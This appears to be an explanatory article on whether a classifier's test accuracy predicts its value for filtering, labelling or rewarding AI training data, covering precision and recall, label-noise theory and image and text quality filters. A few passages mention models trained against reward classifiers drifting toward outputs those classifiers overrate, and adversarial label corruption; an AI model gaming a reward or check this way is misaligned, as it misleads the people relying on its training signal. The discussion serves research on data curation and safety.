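# Does a classifier's accuracy predict how useful it is for filtering or labelling training data?

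## How classifiers shape training data and what accuracy measures

A classifier is a program that assigns an item, such as a web page, an image or a chatbot's answer, to a class: spam or not spam, well written or badly written, harmful or harmless. Developers of AI models use classifiers to prepare training data for larger models. Some classifiers select pages from web crawls too large for people to read, and others supply the labels a model learns to predict or the rewards used to train it. To choose among classifiers, a team normally runs each one on a test set, a collection of items whose correct classes the team already knows, and picks the one with the best score. Whether that score also predicts the quality of the model trained on the resulting data seems to depend on how the classifier is used.

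In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic describe how they tried to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from a pretraining corpus, the text on which a language model is first trained. They built several classifiers, including a large language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted with a description of what to flag, and a much smaller model finetuned (trained further) on labelled examples. On the test documents, the prompted model had an F1 score of 0.96 and the finetuned model 0.94, on a scale from 0 to 1.

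The prompted model took too much compute to run over the whole corpus, so the team added it as a second step after the finetuned classifier and trained a model on the filtered data. That model did slightly better on questions about dangerous weapons than one trained on unfiltered data, though the filter was meant to lower that score. Filtering with the finetuned classifier alone did lower it, and the team kept that classifier.

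This comparison is imperfect because the prompted classifier never filtered the corpus alone, and the gap between 0.96 and 0.94 is small. The test documents were also synthetic answers to exam questions, written by language models, and Chen and colleagues suspect that real web pages looked too different from them. Still, based on the test scores, one would have expected the second step to help.

### The jobs a classifier does

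In that case the classifier worked as a filter, keeping or dropping each document to produce a smaller training set. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method of quality filtering. A team trains a classifier to tell a small trusted collection from ordinary web text, scores every page in the crawl by how much it looks like the trusted collection, and keeps the highest-scoring fraction. The developers of GPT-3, LLaMA and PaLM all used some version of this method.

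Classifier-based filters can remove a large share of the training data. The company Reflection reports in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) that they halved one pool of web text, from 19.5 to 9.7 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Filters can also make smaller changes than dropping whole pages. Reflection repeated its better pages more often during training, and Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed single tokens and left the rest of the page in place.

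A labeller assigns labels to unlabelled items so that another model can learn from them. To find scanned pages with little in them, such as indexes and bare reference lists, Reflection used a large language model (the teacher) to label a sample and trained a small, fast classifier (the student) on those labels. The student then served as a filter, so one project can involve both labelling and filtering. A labeller can also be a hand-written rule, such as one that marks every review containing the word "refund" as a complaint, or an algorithm that derives targets from the data itself without human labels, as in self-supervised learning. A filter's mistake lets in an unwanted item or removes a wanted one, whereas a labeller's mistake puts a wrong answer in the training set, and the student learns from it.

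Classifiers can also supply the rewards used to train a model. The input is a prompt together with the model's own output, the decision is a score, and training pushes the model towards outputs that score higher. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard version for chatbots, developers collect pairs of answers that people have ranked, train a reward model to predict the rankings, then train the language model to raise its reward. Calling a reward model a classifier is a slight stretch, because it returns a number, but Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that developers judge reward models mostly as classifiers, by the share of answer pairs they put in the right order. A verifier, such as a program that runs tests on generated code, does the same job by marking each output right or wrong. This use differs from the others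 because the model in training produces the items that the classifier judges, so those items change as training goes on.

### What the test score measures

Suppose a crawl holds 100,000 pages, of which 1,000 contain harmful information, and a classifier sorts them like this:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful pages | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Harmless pages | 1,980 | 97,020 | 99,000 |
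| All pages | 2,880 | 97,120 | 100,000 |

The base rate is the share of items that are targets before filtering, here 1%. Recall is the share of target items that the classifier flags, here 900 of 1,000, or 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of non-target items that it wrongly flags, here 1,980 of 99,000, or 2%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are targets, here 900 of 2,880, or 31%. So more than two thirds of the pages this filter removes are harmless, even though it wrongly flags only 2% of harmless pages.

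Accuracy in the narrow sense is the share of all items that the classifier gets right, which here is 97.9%. A program that flagged nothing would score 99.0%. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025), a paper on building an Arabic language model, describes a real case in which two quality classifiers reached high accuracy on one set of web text without correctly identifying a single high-quality page.

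Their F1 was zero, which is why many teams prefer that measure. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and it is high only when both are. For the table it is 0.46. On a test set with 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless pages, the same classifier flags 900 of the harmful pages and 20 of the harmless ones, so its precision rises to 98% and its F1 to 0.94, although only the mix of pages has changed. Precision, F1 and accuracy depend on the base rate, while recall and the false-positive rate do not, as long as the pages within each class stay similar. An F1 from a balanced test set is therefore a poor guide to performance on a crawl in which the target is rare.

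Reflection dealt with this when it looked for scanned pages on which the text-recognition software had got stuck repeating text. Such pages are so rare that a random sample would have contained hardly any, so the team over-sampled suspicious pages and weighted each one by the inverse of its chance of selection to make the totals represent the whole corpus. The detector reached 89.5% precision and 92.0% recall, and wrongly flagged 0.06% of clean pages. Together, these figures imply that about one page in 180 had the fault. At the table's 2% false-positive rate, precision on the same corpus would have been around 20%.

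Most classifiers give each item a score, and the developer sets the threshold above which the classifier flags an item. Lowering the threshold catches more targets but usually reduces precision. Precision and recall therefore vary with the threshold, and a published F1 describes only one setting. Rathi and Radford by default used the threshold with the highest F1, which is a reasonable neutral choice. But F1 fixes in advance how misses are weighed against false alarms, and a team removing weapons information may accept losing many harmless pages for each harmful one it catches. AUC, a measure that doesn't depend on a threshold, is the probability that a randomly chosen target item scores higher than a randomly chosen non-target. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

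These are all forms of standalone accuracy, which is how well a classifier scores on its own labelled test set. They don't distinguish random errors from systematic ones, which follow some property of the items that a model could learn.

### Judging a classifier by the model it produces

The other way to judge a classifier is to train a model on its output. *Data Filtering Networks* (Fang, Madappally Jose et al., 2023) calls the dataset that a filter leaves behind the induced dataset, and a model trained on it the induced model. The paper defines a filter's quality as the performance of its induced model, and reports that an image model's accuracy did not track its quality as a filter. The term "induced model" can also describe a model trained with a labeller or a reward. A classifier's usefulness is then how much better the induced model does on a stated outcome than a model trained without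 the classifier.

That definition leaves several things unspecified, including the outcome, and the answer can change with each. Nait Saada and colleagues found that stricter quality filtering generally raised a model's score on a science exam but did not necessarily make it better at predicting the text of the trusted collection used to define "quality". Some models trained on heavily filtered data predicted that text worse than a model trained on the unfiltered crawl. In safety work, the outcome usually has two parts. Chen and colleagues, for example, wanted scores on weapons questions to fall while scores in ordinary chemistry and biology held steady.

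The training method also matters. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained the same small language model on two versions of a public web dataset, one with duplicates removed more strictly. The original version gave the better model at one learning rate (the size of the steps in which training adjusts a model), but the stricter version did at a slightly higher rate. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) similarly reports that results can drop significantly when the reward model comes from a different model family than the language model being trained, so the top scorer on its benchmark may be the wrong choice for a given project.

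The baseline also matters, because a filter changes both which items a model sees and how many. A fair comparison has to separate the two effects. Chen and colleagues drew their filtered set from a larger pool so that both models trained on the same number of examples. *Data filtering methods for training language models* (2026) compares each filter with the random removal of equally many examples, which is a good check on whether the filter's choices matter at all. Reflection's headline comparison uses a rival public classifier as the baseline. Reflection's classifier gave 1.35 times the computing efficiency, meaning that training on the rival's selection would take about 1.35 times as much computation to reach the same result. This does not directly measure the gain over using no filter.

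### Three claims that are easy to confuse

The claim that more accurate classifiers make better training data can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

The most modest version of the claim is that accuracy predicts usefulness among classifiers with the same design and the same definition of the target, where one is simply bigger or better trained. Rathi and Radford built a series of such classifiers to remove medical knowledge, a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and found that those with higher test scores filtered more effectively. This pattern should usually hold, because such similar classifiers probably make similar kinds of mistakes, and the better one makes fewer.

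The claim that scores can rank classifiers of different kinds is bolder, because their mistakes may have little in common. Examples are a simple word-counting model and a prompted large language model, or two classifiers that learned different ideas of quality. The image filters of Fang and colleagues are evidence against this claim, and so is the Anthropic case, though it is fairly weak evidence for the reasons above. Reflection's results support the claim. The company warned that agreement with human judgments "does not necessarily predict" value in training, so it ran inexpensive tests alongside training runs, and its own classifier came first in both. The choice of test still affected the lower ranks, where two public classifiers swapped places between two of the inexpensive tests.

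Whether a high score is enough for safety is a separate question from whether classifiers with higher scores are more useful. In a corpus of ten billion documents where one in ten thousand is dangerous, a filter with 99% recall removes 990,000 dangerous documents and leaves 10,000. Whether those 10,000 can teach a model the dangerous skill depends on the model and the documents, so testing the classifier can't settle it. The labels may also differ from what the filter is meant to remove. Rathi and Radford describe their classifier's objective as "really a proxy" for their actual target, which is any text that builds the capability. Some text does that without mentioning the subject, so a classifier could score perfectly and still leave the capability partly in place. When a classifier is used to provide rewards, training can also steer the model towards outputs that the classifier overrates.

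### The price of the real test

Classifiers' test scores are debated because training runs are expensive. A small classifier gets through a few thousand test documents in minutes, but a full-scale comparison of two classifiers requires applying each to the corpus and then training a model on each result. *Gaperon* (2025), the report on a family of French and English models, puts applying a classifier to 6.5 billion documents at about 2,800 GPU hours. For training, *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports about 56 days on 1,024 GPUs for its larger model, 47 of them for pretraining, at a cost of roughly $2.75 million. Reflection pretrained Beam in under four weeks, but on 6,144 newer GPUs. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the training time of leading language models has grown by about 1.4 times a year since 2020.

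Teams therefore turn to proxy runs, small training runs that stand in for the large one. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) compared ways of cleaning web text by training models of 1.7 billion parameters that differed only in their data. The comparison took more than 70 models and about 80,000 GPU hours, or about seven weeks on a single GPU for each model. A company can afford that, but each run still takes thousands of times longer than computing a test score. A proxy run also gives only a prediction of what will happen at full scale. The reversal that Wang and colleagues saw between two learning rates occurred in small models of this kind.

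## Why classifiers with the same error rate can do different damage

A team can work out part of a classifier's effect without a training run if it knows how many of the errors are misses (target items the classifier fails to flag) and how many are false alarms (other items it flags by mistake). The arithmetic is simplest for a filter that removes unwanted documents.

### What a filter leaves behind

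Let p be the base rate, r the recall and f the false-positive rate. Unwanted documents make up a share p of the crawl and the filter misses a fraction 1 − r of them, so the ones that survive amount to p(1 − r) of the original crawl. The good documents that survive amount to (1 − p)(1 − f). The unwanted share of the kept data is therefore:

p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

Suppose a crawl holds 1,000,000 documents, of which 1% are unwanted. Filter A flags very little, and filter B flags freely.

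| | No filter | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0% | 60% | 98% |
| False-positive rate | 0% | 0.1% | 5% |
| Unwanted documents left | 10,000 | 4,000 | 200 |
| Good documents lost | 0 | 990 | 49,500 |
| Unwanted share of kept data | 1% | 0.40% | 0.02% |
| Accuracy | 99.0% | 99.5% | 95.0% |
| F1 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.28 |

Filter A has higher accuracy and F1 than filter B, but it leaves 20 times as many unwanted documents. B's accuracy is even lower than that of keeping every document. When unwanted documents are this rare, their share of the kept data is close to p(1 − r), where p is their share before filtering and r is recall. Recall therefore largely determines the remaining contamination, while the false-positive rate determines how much good text the team loses. Raising B's recall from 98% to 99% would halve the contamination but raise its accuracy by only 0.01 percentage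 points.

Two filters with the same accuracy can still do different amounts of damage. Filter A makes 4,990 errors in total. A filter that missed 1,000 unwanted documents and wrongly flagged 3,990 good ones would make the same number of errors but leave a quarter of the contamination.

Which filter is better depends on how much harm each kind of error does. B misses 3,800 fewer unwanted documents than A but discards 48,510 more good ones, so it is the better choice if one missed document does more harm than losing about 13 good ones. Choosing by accuracy treats the two errors as equally harmful. For ordinary junk, a missed document may do less harm than losing one good document, since *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) found pretraining "surprisingly resilient" to unfiltered web text. Missing a document with instructions for making a nerve agent surely does far more harm than losing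 13 good ones.

The damage from a false alarm also depends on how flagged documents are used. *DETER* (2026) describes a method that removes medical text from ordinary pretraining and also trains the model against such text, to make the knowledge harder to restore later. With one classifier selecting text for both steps, a false alarm would remove a good document from the training set and could also push the model away from that document's content. The paper did not vary the quality of its classifier, so the size of this effect is unknown.

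### What a missed document costs

The break-even figure of 13 assumes that every missed document does the same harm. Experiments suggest that the harm per document varies, though their results differ on how it varies.

*No Safe Dose* (Friedrich, Helff and colleagues, 2026) trained the same image generator on sets with different shares of unsafe images, such as violent or sexual ones. When the training data contained no unsafe images, 16.6% of the generated images were unsafe. This rose to 20.6% when 1.2% of the training images were unsafe, 25.5% at 5% and 26.4% at 9.6%. (Most of the test prompts were written to provoke unsafe images; on harmless prompts all the models stayed near 1%.) The first percentage point of contamination did more harm than the last four or five. If that holds elsewhere, a filter that cuts contamination from 10% to 5% achieves very little, and most of the benefit comes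 from removing the remaining 5%.

The share of unsafe images also mattered more than their number. With the same 96,000 unsafe images in the training set, 20.6% of a model's outputs were unsafe when the set had 8 million images, and 26.2% when it had 1 million. This supports judging a filter by the formula above, which gives a share, though the team trained each model for the same number of steps.

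Facts in text may follow a different curve. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) planted invented facts in training text and found that a model's score on questions about them rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of times it had seen each fact. On such a curve, halving the exposures lowers the score by the same amount whether the model starts from 1,000 or from 10. A filter with 60% recall would therefore have little effect on a fact that many documents repeat.

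Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, found a threshold instead. They mixed invented biographies into web text and trained models of 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. A 70-million-parameter model memorised almost none of the 320,000 biographies when they made up 25% or less of the training data, and began to learn them steadily only above 30%. At 20%, it had still memorised almost none after seeing each biography about 3,000 times. Their explanation is that a small model has limited capacity and training uses that capacity for whatever lowers prediction error most, so the model does not learn facts that make up too little of the data.

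These percentages come from small models and a very large number of facts, so they shouldn't be applied to a real filter. The finding that the critical share falls as models grow is more useful. It means filters A and B could look equally good in a small proxy run, because the small model learns nothing from the unwanted data either filter leaves in, but differ greatly at full scale.

### Random errors in labels

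A labeller's errors work differently, because the student can compare many labels. *Learning From Noisy Examples* (Angluin and Laird, 1988) gave the original analysis of random label errors. Its example is a customs official who learns to recognise smugglers from the results of luggage searches. Some searches miss hidden goods, and some innocent travellers carry goods that someone else planted. Each recorded result is wrong with the same probability e, independently of the others. The official has a fixed list of candidate rules and picks the one that disagrees with the records least often.

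Consider a rule whose true error rate is d. It disagrees with a record when the rule is wrong and the record right, which happens with probability d(1 − e), or when the rule is right and the record wrong, which happens with probability (1 − d)e. Together these make:

disagreement rate = e + (1 − 2e)d

Every rule therefore looks worse than it is, and the differences between rules shrink by the factor 1 − 2e. Their order stays the same, so the rule that fits the noisy records best is, on average, also the best rule. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, points out that this holds even when none of the rules is perfect.

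The smaller differences take more data to detect. Chance variation in a measured disagreement rate falls with the square root of the number of examples, so detecting a gap half as wide takes four times as many. The data needed therefore grows roughly as 1/(1 − 2e)², where e is the error rate. Compared with error-free labels, this is about 1.6 times as much data at an error rate of 10%, 2.8 times at 20%, 25 times at 40% and 100 times at 45%, and at 50% the labels carry no information.

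Angluin and Laird's theorem makes this exact for a list of N rules. To end up with a true error below ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to have

2 ln(2N/δ) / [ε²(1 − 2e)²]

examples. With 1,000 rules, a target error of 10% and 95% confidence, that comes to about 5,900 examples at 20% noise and 53,000 at 40%. The official doesn't need to know e in advance, because the disagreement rate of the best-fitting rule gives an estimate of it. Better algorithms can improve the dependence on ε but not the factor for noise: *Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms* (2016) proves a lower bound that contains the same 1/(1 − 2e)², even for a learner running on a quantum computer.

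Most labellers don't err equally often on both classes. A keyword rule may miss 40% of complaints and almost never mislabel praise. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, analysed this case, and in their results the factor 1 − 2e becomes

J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

where the false-negative rate is the share of targets that the labeller misses, so J is also recall minus the false-positive rate. Statisticians know it as Youden's index, after Youden (1950), in *Index for rating diagnostic tests*, who proposed it for medical tests. A perfect labeller has a J of 1, and one whose labels are unrelated to the truth has a J of 0. The data needed grows at worst as about 1/J².

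Filter B is the better labeller by J, at 0.93 against 0.60 for filter A, although A is ahead on accuracy and F1. By the 1/J² guide, training on A's labels takes 2.8 times as much data as training on perfect labels, and training on B's takes 1.2 times as much. But the guide ignores the base rate. The target is so rare here that five out of six items B marks as targets are not targets. A student model that has to pick out the rare class could still do better with A's labels in some parts of the data.

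Unequal errors also shift the student's decisions, and more data doesn't correct this. Natarajan and colleagues give a formula for the shift. A student that fits A's labels as well as possible will call an item a target only if its true probability of being one exceeds 83%, instead of 50%, because A mislabels so many real targets. For B, the threshold is 48%. A developer can correct the shift by weighting mistakes on the two classes differently in training, and can find suitable weights by trial and error. On one artificial dataset, methods of this kind kept accuracy above 88% with 40% of the labels corrupted.

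All of this rests on assumptions that real classifiers seldom fully meet. Errors must depend only on the true class, and an error on one item must not make an error on another more likely. The labeller must be better than chance, and the noise must affect only the labels, not the choice of items. The student must also be able to find the best-fitting rule, which Angluin and Laird showed is computationally hard even for some very simple rules. Averaging also needs many different items with features in common. A model that passes repeatedly over one small set is trained on the same wrong labels each time, and a large network can memorise them.

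### Errors that more data does not remove

The most likely of these assumptions to fail is that errors depend only on the true class. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls an error random if it is independent of the item once the true answer is given, and systematic if it depends on the item's properties.

Suppose two labellers sort reviews into complaints and praise, each with 95% accuracy. One flips 5% of its labels at random. The other mislabels only the 5% of reviews that praise a quick refund, because it marks every review containing "refund" as a complaint. With enough data, a model trained on the first labeller's labels approaches perfect accuracy, because correct labels outnumber wrong ones in any group of similar reviews. A model trained on the second's labels learns to classify praise for a refund as a complaint, and more data reinforces the mistake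 because those reviews are always mislabelled.

A labeller can mislead the model trained on its labels even when its errors are much less consistent. Angluin and Laird describe a case with two kinds of item, both in the target class. The rare kind makes up 10% of the data and is mislabelled 60% of the time, while the common kind is mislabelled 48% of the time. The true rule conflicts with 49.2% of all labels, but a rule that wrongly excludes the rare kind conflicts with only 47.2%. The wrong rule therefore fits the labels better, even though most of them are correct.

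The damage comes from the 60% error rate. If the labels were wrong slightly less than half the time on both kinds of item, the true rule would still fit them best, even if the two error rates differed. So a labeller that makes more mistakes on difficult items is a problem only when the student can recognise a group of items on which the labels are usually wrong. If the student can't tell those items from others, the errors are effectively random for it, so labels that mislead a strong student can be harmless to a weaker one.

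Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024) generalised this in *Label Noise*. For each item, they take the ratio of how strongly the noisy labels favour the right class to how strongly the true labels do. With two classes, this ratio is (noisy probability − ½) / (true probability − ½), and they set it to zero where the noisy labels favour the wrong class. For random flips, the ratio is 1 − 2e for every item, which gives the same data requirement as before.

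Suppose the labels favour the wrong class on a share s of the items. Zhu and colleagues prove that in the worst case no method can get its extra error below s/2, however much data it has, because the labels don't show which items those are or what the right answers would be. With enough data, training on the labels as if they were correct adds at most about s, so more elaborate methods have little room for improvement. *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion. Correcting a systematic error requires outside information, such as a small set of trusted labels or a second labeller that makes different mistakes.

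Deliberate corruption is even worse. Diochnos presents a theorem by Kearns and Li about an adversary who can replace both an item and its label at randomly chosen moments. A learner can guarantee an error below ε only if the corrupted share stays below ε/(1 + ε), or about 4.8% for a 5% error. The proof uses a rare kind of item that makes up 5% of the data. The adversary adds wrongly labelled copies until they are as common as the correct ones, so no learner can tell which labels to believe. Randomly flipping 40% of the labels would only have multiplied the amount of data the learner needs by 25.

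An ordinary labeller has no such intent, but errors in a classifier that supplies rewards can do similar damage. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) call a systematic false positive exploitable when the model being trained can produce the feature that triggers it often enough for training to reinforce it. In controlled experiments by Egashira and colleagues, the outcome depended on the pattern of a verifier's errors, not the overall error rate.

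### Why a filter's random misses do not average out

When a classifier is used to label data, random errors are generally harmless and systematic ones are dangerous, but this is not true when it is used to filter data.

Correct labels on similar items can outweigh a wrong label. But when a filter misses a document, the model trains on it like any other text. If the document explains how to culture a pathogen, the model learns from the explanation, and no other document in the corpus contradicts it. A larger crawl doesn't help. With ten times as many documents, filter A leaves 40,000 unwanted ones instead of 4,000, which is the same proportion. When Rathi and Radford flipped labels at random to imitate a worse classifier, filtering became substantially less effective.

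Whether a filter's misses are random or systematic still matters, but which is worse depends on how models learn. Suppose the 10,000 unwanted documents in the example cover 100 dangerous facts, with 100 documents on each, and a filter with 90% recall misses 1,000. If the misses are random, about 10 documents remain on each fact. If they are systematic, for instance because the classifier fails on one language, all 100 documents may remain on each of 10 facts and none on the other 90.

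Suppose also that the model's chance of learning a fact rises logarithmically with the number of exposures, from one in three after 10 exposures to two in three after 100. The model then learns about 33 facts if the classifier's misses are random and about 7 if they are systematic. If the model instead learns only the facts it sees at least 50 times, it learns none when the misses are random and 10 when they are systematic. The classifier's recall is 90% in every case. A team that fears the model will learn one complete set of instructions should probably worry more about systematic misses, since a dangerous task may require only 10 related facts.

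False alarms also do more damage when they are concentrated in one subject. Filter B discards 5% of the good documents. If that loss were spread evenly across subjects, the corpus would be slightly smaller and most projects would hardly notice, but the same number of false alarms could remove nearly all the chemistry from a crawl in which chemistry makes up 5%.

### What else a single score hides

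A threshold that suits one corpus may not suit another. People commonly choose the threshold with the highest J, but *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio* (Smits, 2010) points out that this choice implies a judgment of how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm, and that the judgment depends on the base rate. If half the documents are targets, choosing this threshold means treating the two errors as equally bad. If 1% are targets, it means treating a miss as 99 times as bad. A team that picks the threshold on a balanced test set and then applies it to a crawl with 1% targets is therefore weighting misses 99 to 1, perhaps without noticing. J also doesn't show which kind of error a classifier makes more often. *Binary diagnostic tests* gives an example in which a test with 90% recall and a 30% false-positive rate has the same J as one with 70% recall and a 10% false-positive rate.

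Coverage is the share of the data that the classifier examines. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes a filter for biological-weapons knowledge that passes a document to a trained classifier only if it contains enough listed terms, such as "pathogen". About 92% of the pretraining documents never reached the classifier. This saves compute, but the recall of the whole system is the classifier's recall multiplied by the share of targets that the word list lets through. If the list let through 80% of the dangerous documents and the classifier caught 98% of those, the system would catch about 78% overall. A test set drawn only from documents that had passed the list would measure the 98%, not the 78%.

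Accuracy and F1 also don't measure how confident the classifier is, since any two scores above the threshold, such as 0.51 and 0.99, count the same. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so cubing every score would leave it unchanged while turning a 0.9 into about 0.73. This change wouldn't affect a filter that keeps the top-scoring tenth of its pages, but it would matter if the student learns to reproduce the scores or if the scores determine how often a page appears in training.

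The label a classifier predicts may also correspond poorly to the desired outcome. Friedrich and colleagues removed every image that any of four safety classifiers flagged, which was 14.7% of the pool, but 13.6% of the generated images were still unsafe. In a separate test, replacing the component that reads the prompt with a safety-trained version lowered the rate from 16.6% to 9.6%, a larger improvement than removing the flagged images achieved. The effect also varied widely by category of unsafe image. Weapons accounted for 37.5% of the unsafe images in the original data but for only 0.8 of the 4.1 percentage points that unsafe images added to the rate of unsafe outputs. A classifier could therefore gain considerable recall by detecting weapons better, with little effect on how often the model produces unsafe images.

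## Filters that select high-quality web data

Developers of quality filters train a classifier to detect a proxy that they hope correlates with how much the data would improve a model, such as whether a caption fits its picture or whether a page resembles a trusted collection. No test set labels web pages by the improvement itself, because measuring it for even one page would take a training run. The classifier's test score therefore measures only how well it detects the proxy.

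### Matching pictures to captions

Image models such as OpenAI's CLIP learn from pictures paired with text that appeared beside them on the web. CLIP has one network that turns an image into a list of numbers and another that does the same for text. Training makes the two lists more similar when the image and text come from the same pair, and less similar when they don't. The trained model can then classify pictures without having learned from labelled examples. The user writes a caption for each possible class, such as "a photo of a beagle", and the model picks the caption whose list is closest to the picture's. Developers usually measure the accuracy of these classifications on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

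The same model can serve as a filter. For each pair in a crawl it computes the cosine similarity between the image's list u and the text's list v:

similarity = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The result is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. The filter keeps every pair that scores above a threshold, for example 0.3. The makers of LAION-2B, a public set of about two billion pairs, used one of OpenAI's CLIP models this way.

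Fang and colleagues found that a CLIP model's ImageNet accuracy was not correlated with how well it filtered training data. They used DataComp, a benchmark that fixes the pool of raw pairs and the training budget so that only the filter varies. They filtered the same pool of 128 million pairs with a range of CLIP models, trained a new model on each result and measured the new model's ImageNet accuracy. One filter scored 30% lower on ImageNet than OpenAI's model but selected data that was just as good. The more accurate CLIP models that other groups had released were therefore not necessarily better filters, and there was little reason to expect that each better model could select the data for a still better one.

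The result is a little less surprising given that ImageNet accuracy measures a different skill from the one the filter needs. ImageNet tests whether a model can tell a beagle from a basset hound, while the filter has to notice problems such as a caption that is only a file name. A test on pairs that people had marked as matching or mismatched might have predicted the outcome better, but the paper doesn't include one. The result is therefore strong evidence against choosing a filter by its score on some other task, and weaker evidence against testing filters in general.

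The filter's own training data did matter. Fang and colleagues trained a series of filters on 10 million pairs each, starting with pairs from a cleaned collection called Conceptual 12M and replacing more and more of them with raw web pairs. The filters' ImageNet accuracy declined steadily as the raw share grew, but even a small raw share left them selecting data only slightly better than the unfiltered pool. Accuracy and filtering value moved in the same direction here, since the filters shared one design, but the mild decline in accuracy was a poor guide to how sharply filtering value fell.

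They also compared filter designs. Some filters were binary classifiers that learned, from images alone, to tell a trusted collection from raw web pairs. Another, M3AE, learned to reconstruct hidden parts of a pair and kept the pairs it reconstructed well. The table gives the accuracy of the models trained on the pairs each filter selected from the pool of 128 million.

| Filter | Trusted data it learned from | ImageNet | Average of 38 tasks |
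|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 17.6% | 25.8% |
| Binary classifier, small network | ImageNet | 24.2% | 29.2% |
| Binary classifier on CLIP features | ImageNet | 26.6% | 29.5% |
| Binary classifier, small network | Conceptual 12M | 20.3% | 25.7% |
| Binary classifier on CLIP features | Conceptual 12M | 21.8% | 27.6% |
| M3AE | Conceptual 12M | 23.7% | 29.7% |
| CLIP similarity | Conceptual 12M | 28.9% | 33.5% |

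With Conceptual 12M as the trusted data, filtering with the small binary classifier was no better on average than not filtering, while filtering by CLIP similarity added almost eight percentage points. Using a binary classifier means assuming that certain kinds of picture are good, whereas filtering by CLIP similarity keeps any kind of picture that its text describes.

The paper also reports contrary evidence that several standard ways of improving a model improved filters based on CLIP similarity. Artificially varying the filter's training images raised the induced model's average score from 53.6% to 54.2%, and longer training with larger batches raised it from 54.5% to 55.0%. Further training of the filter on three well-curated collections, including ImageNet, raised the average from 55.0% to 56.0% and ImageNet accuracy from 62.4% to 67.8%. Most of that gain was on ImageNet, whose training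 images the filter had just seen, although accuracy on altered versions of ImageNet also rose, from 50.8% to 54.0%. Larger filters helped little, and combining several filters didn't help at all. Standard methods can therefore improve a filter of a given design, even though accuracy doesn't help in choosing among models with different training data.

The finished filter was trained on 357 million pairs with human-verified captions and kept the top 15% of a pool of 12.8 billion. A model trained on the selected pairs reached 81.4% on ImageNet, compared with 79.2% for the best earlier public dataset. The verified pairs were more useful for training the filter than for training the final model. Mixing them into a set filtered by OpenAI's CLIP produced a model that reached only 77.4%, and adding them to the new filter's own selection changed almost nothing. Another filter, trained on only about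 30 million public pairs, selected slightly better data than OpenAI's CLIP, which was trained on 400 million.

### Comparing web pages with a trusted collection

Text has no caption to check against, so most text filters use the binary design and keep the pages that look most like a trusted collection. Nait Saada and colleagues built such a filter by first converting each document into a list of 384 numbers that roughly represents its content. They then trained a simple classifier (logistic regression) to tell a trusted collection from an equal number of random web pages. One trusted collection was OpenOrca, a set of three million questions with answers written by language models. They chose the classifier's one adjustable setting by measuring accuracy on documents held back from training.

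The recipe therefore uses standalone accuracy directly, but the labels record only where a document came from, so an excellent web page counts as a negative example and a poor OpenOrca answer as a positive one. The classifier can also reach high accuracy through differences unrelated to quality. OpenOrca's documents are shorter than typical web pages, and the classifier learned to give short pages high scores. A more accurate classifier might therefore only be better at using length to tell the two sources apart.

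Even a perfect classifier would not select the pages most typical of the trusted collection. With equal numbers of examples from each side, the ideal score for a document depends only on the ratio

r = (frequency in the trusted collection) / (frequency in the crawl)

and equals r / (r + 1). Suppose that biographies make up 5% of the trusted collection and 2.5% of the crawl, while worked physics problems make up 1% of the collection and 0.01% of the crawl. Biographies have a ratio of 2 and a score of 0.67. Physics problems have a ratio of 100 and a score of 0.99, so a strict filter keeps them and drops the biographies, although biographies are five times as common in the trusted collection. Pages score highly when they are both fairly common in the collection and rare on the web.

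Stricter filtering raised scores on a science exam, ARC-Easy, without reliably improving prediction of the trusted text, because the classifier favoured some of the trusted text over the rest. Nait Saada and colleagues split one trusted collection, KnowledgePile, into ten parts by classifier score. As the filter became stricter, the trained models got steadily better at predicting the highest-scoring tenth and much worse at predicting the lowest-scoring tenth. Averaged over all ten parts, the prediction error first fell and then rose. The highest-scoring parts were also the closest in content to the exam.

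For comparison, the team tried importance sampling, which sorts text into thousands of clusters and draws from the crawl until each cluster has the same share as in the trusted collection. With OpenOrca as the collection, models trained on the resulting data predicted OpenOrca better than those trained on the classifier's selection, but had lower exam scores. When the trusted collection was the exam questions, imitating them closely did improve exam scores. Close imitation seems to help if the collection is exactly what the developer wants the model to be good at, which is seldom true of a collection chosen for general quality.

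### Removing noise or finding gold

The same paper also claims that filtered web text can be better training data than the trusted collection. Real trusted collections are too small for a fair comparison, so the team built a large one. They used OpenOrca to select the top 20% of the crawl and treated this selection as the new trusted collection. They then trained a second classifier on it and kept the top 1% of what that classifier selected. Under the same training conditions, a model trained on the 20% selection scored 50.1%, and one trained on the final 1% scored 53.8%.

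The experiment shows that a team doesn't always need more data like the reference set. But the "trusted collection" was web text that had passed a fairly loose filter, so the experiment mostly compares mild filtering with severe filtering. The study had no large library of well-edited books, so it doesn't show that filtered web pages are better than one.

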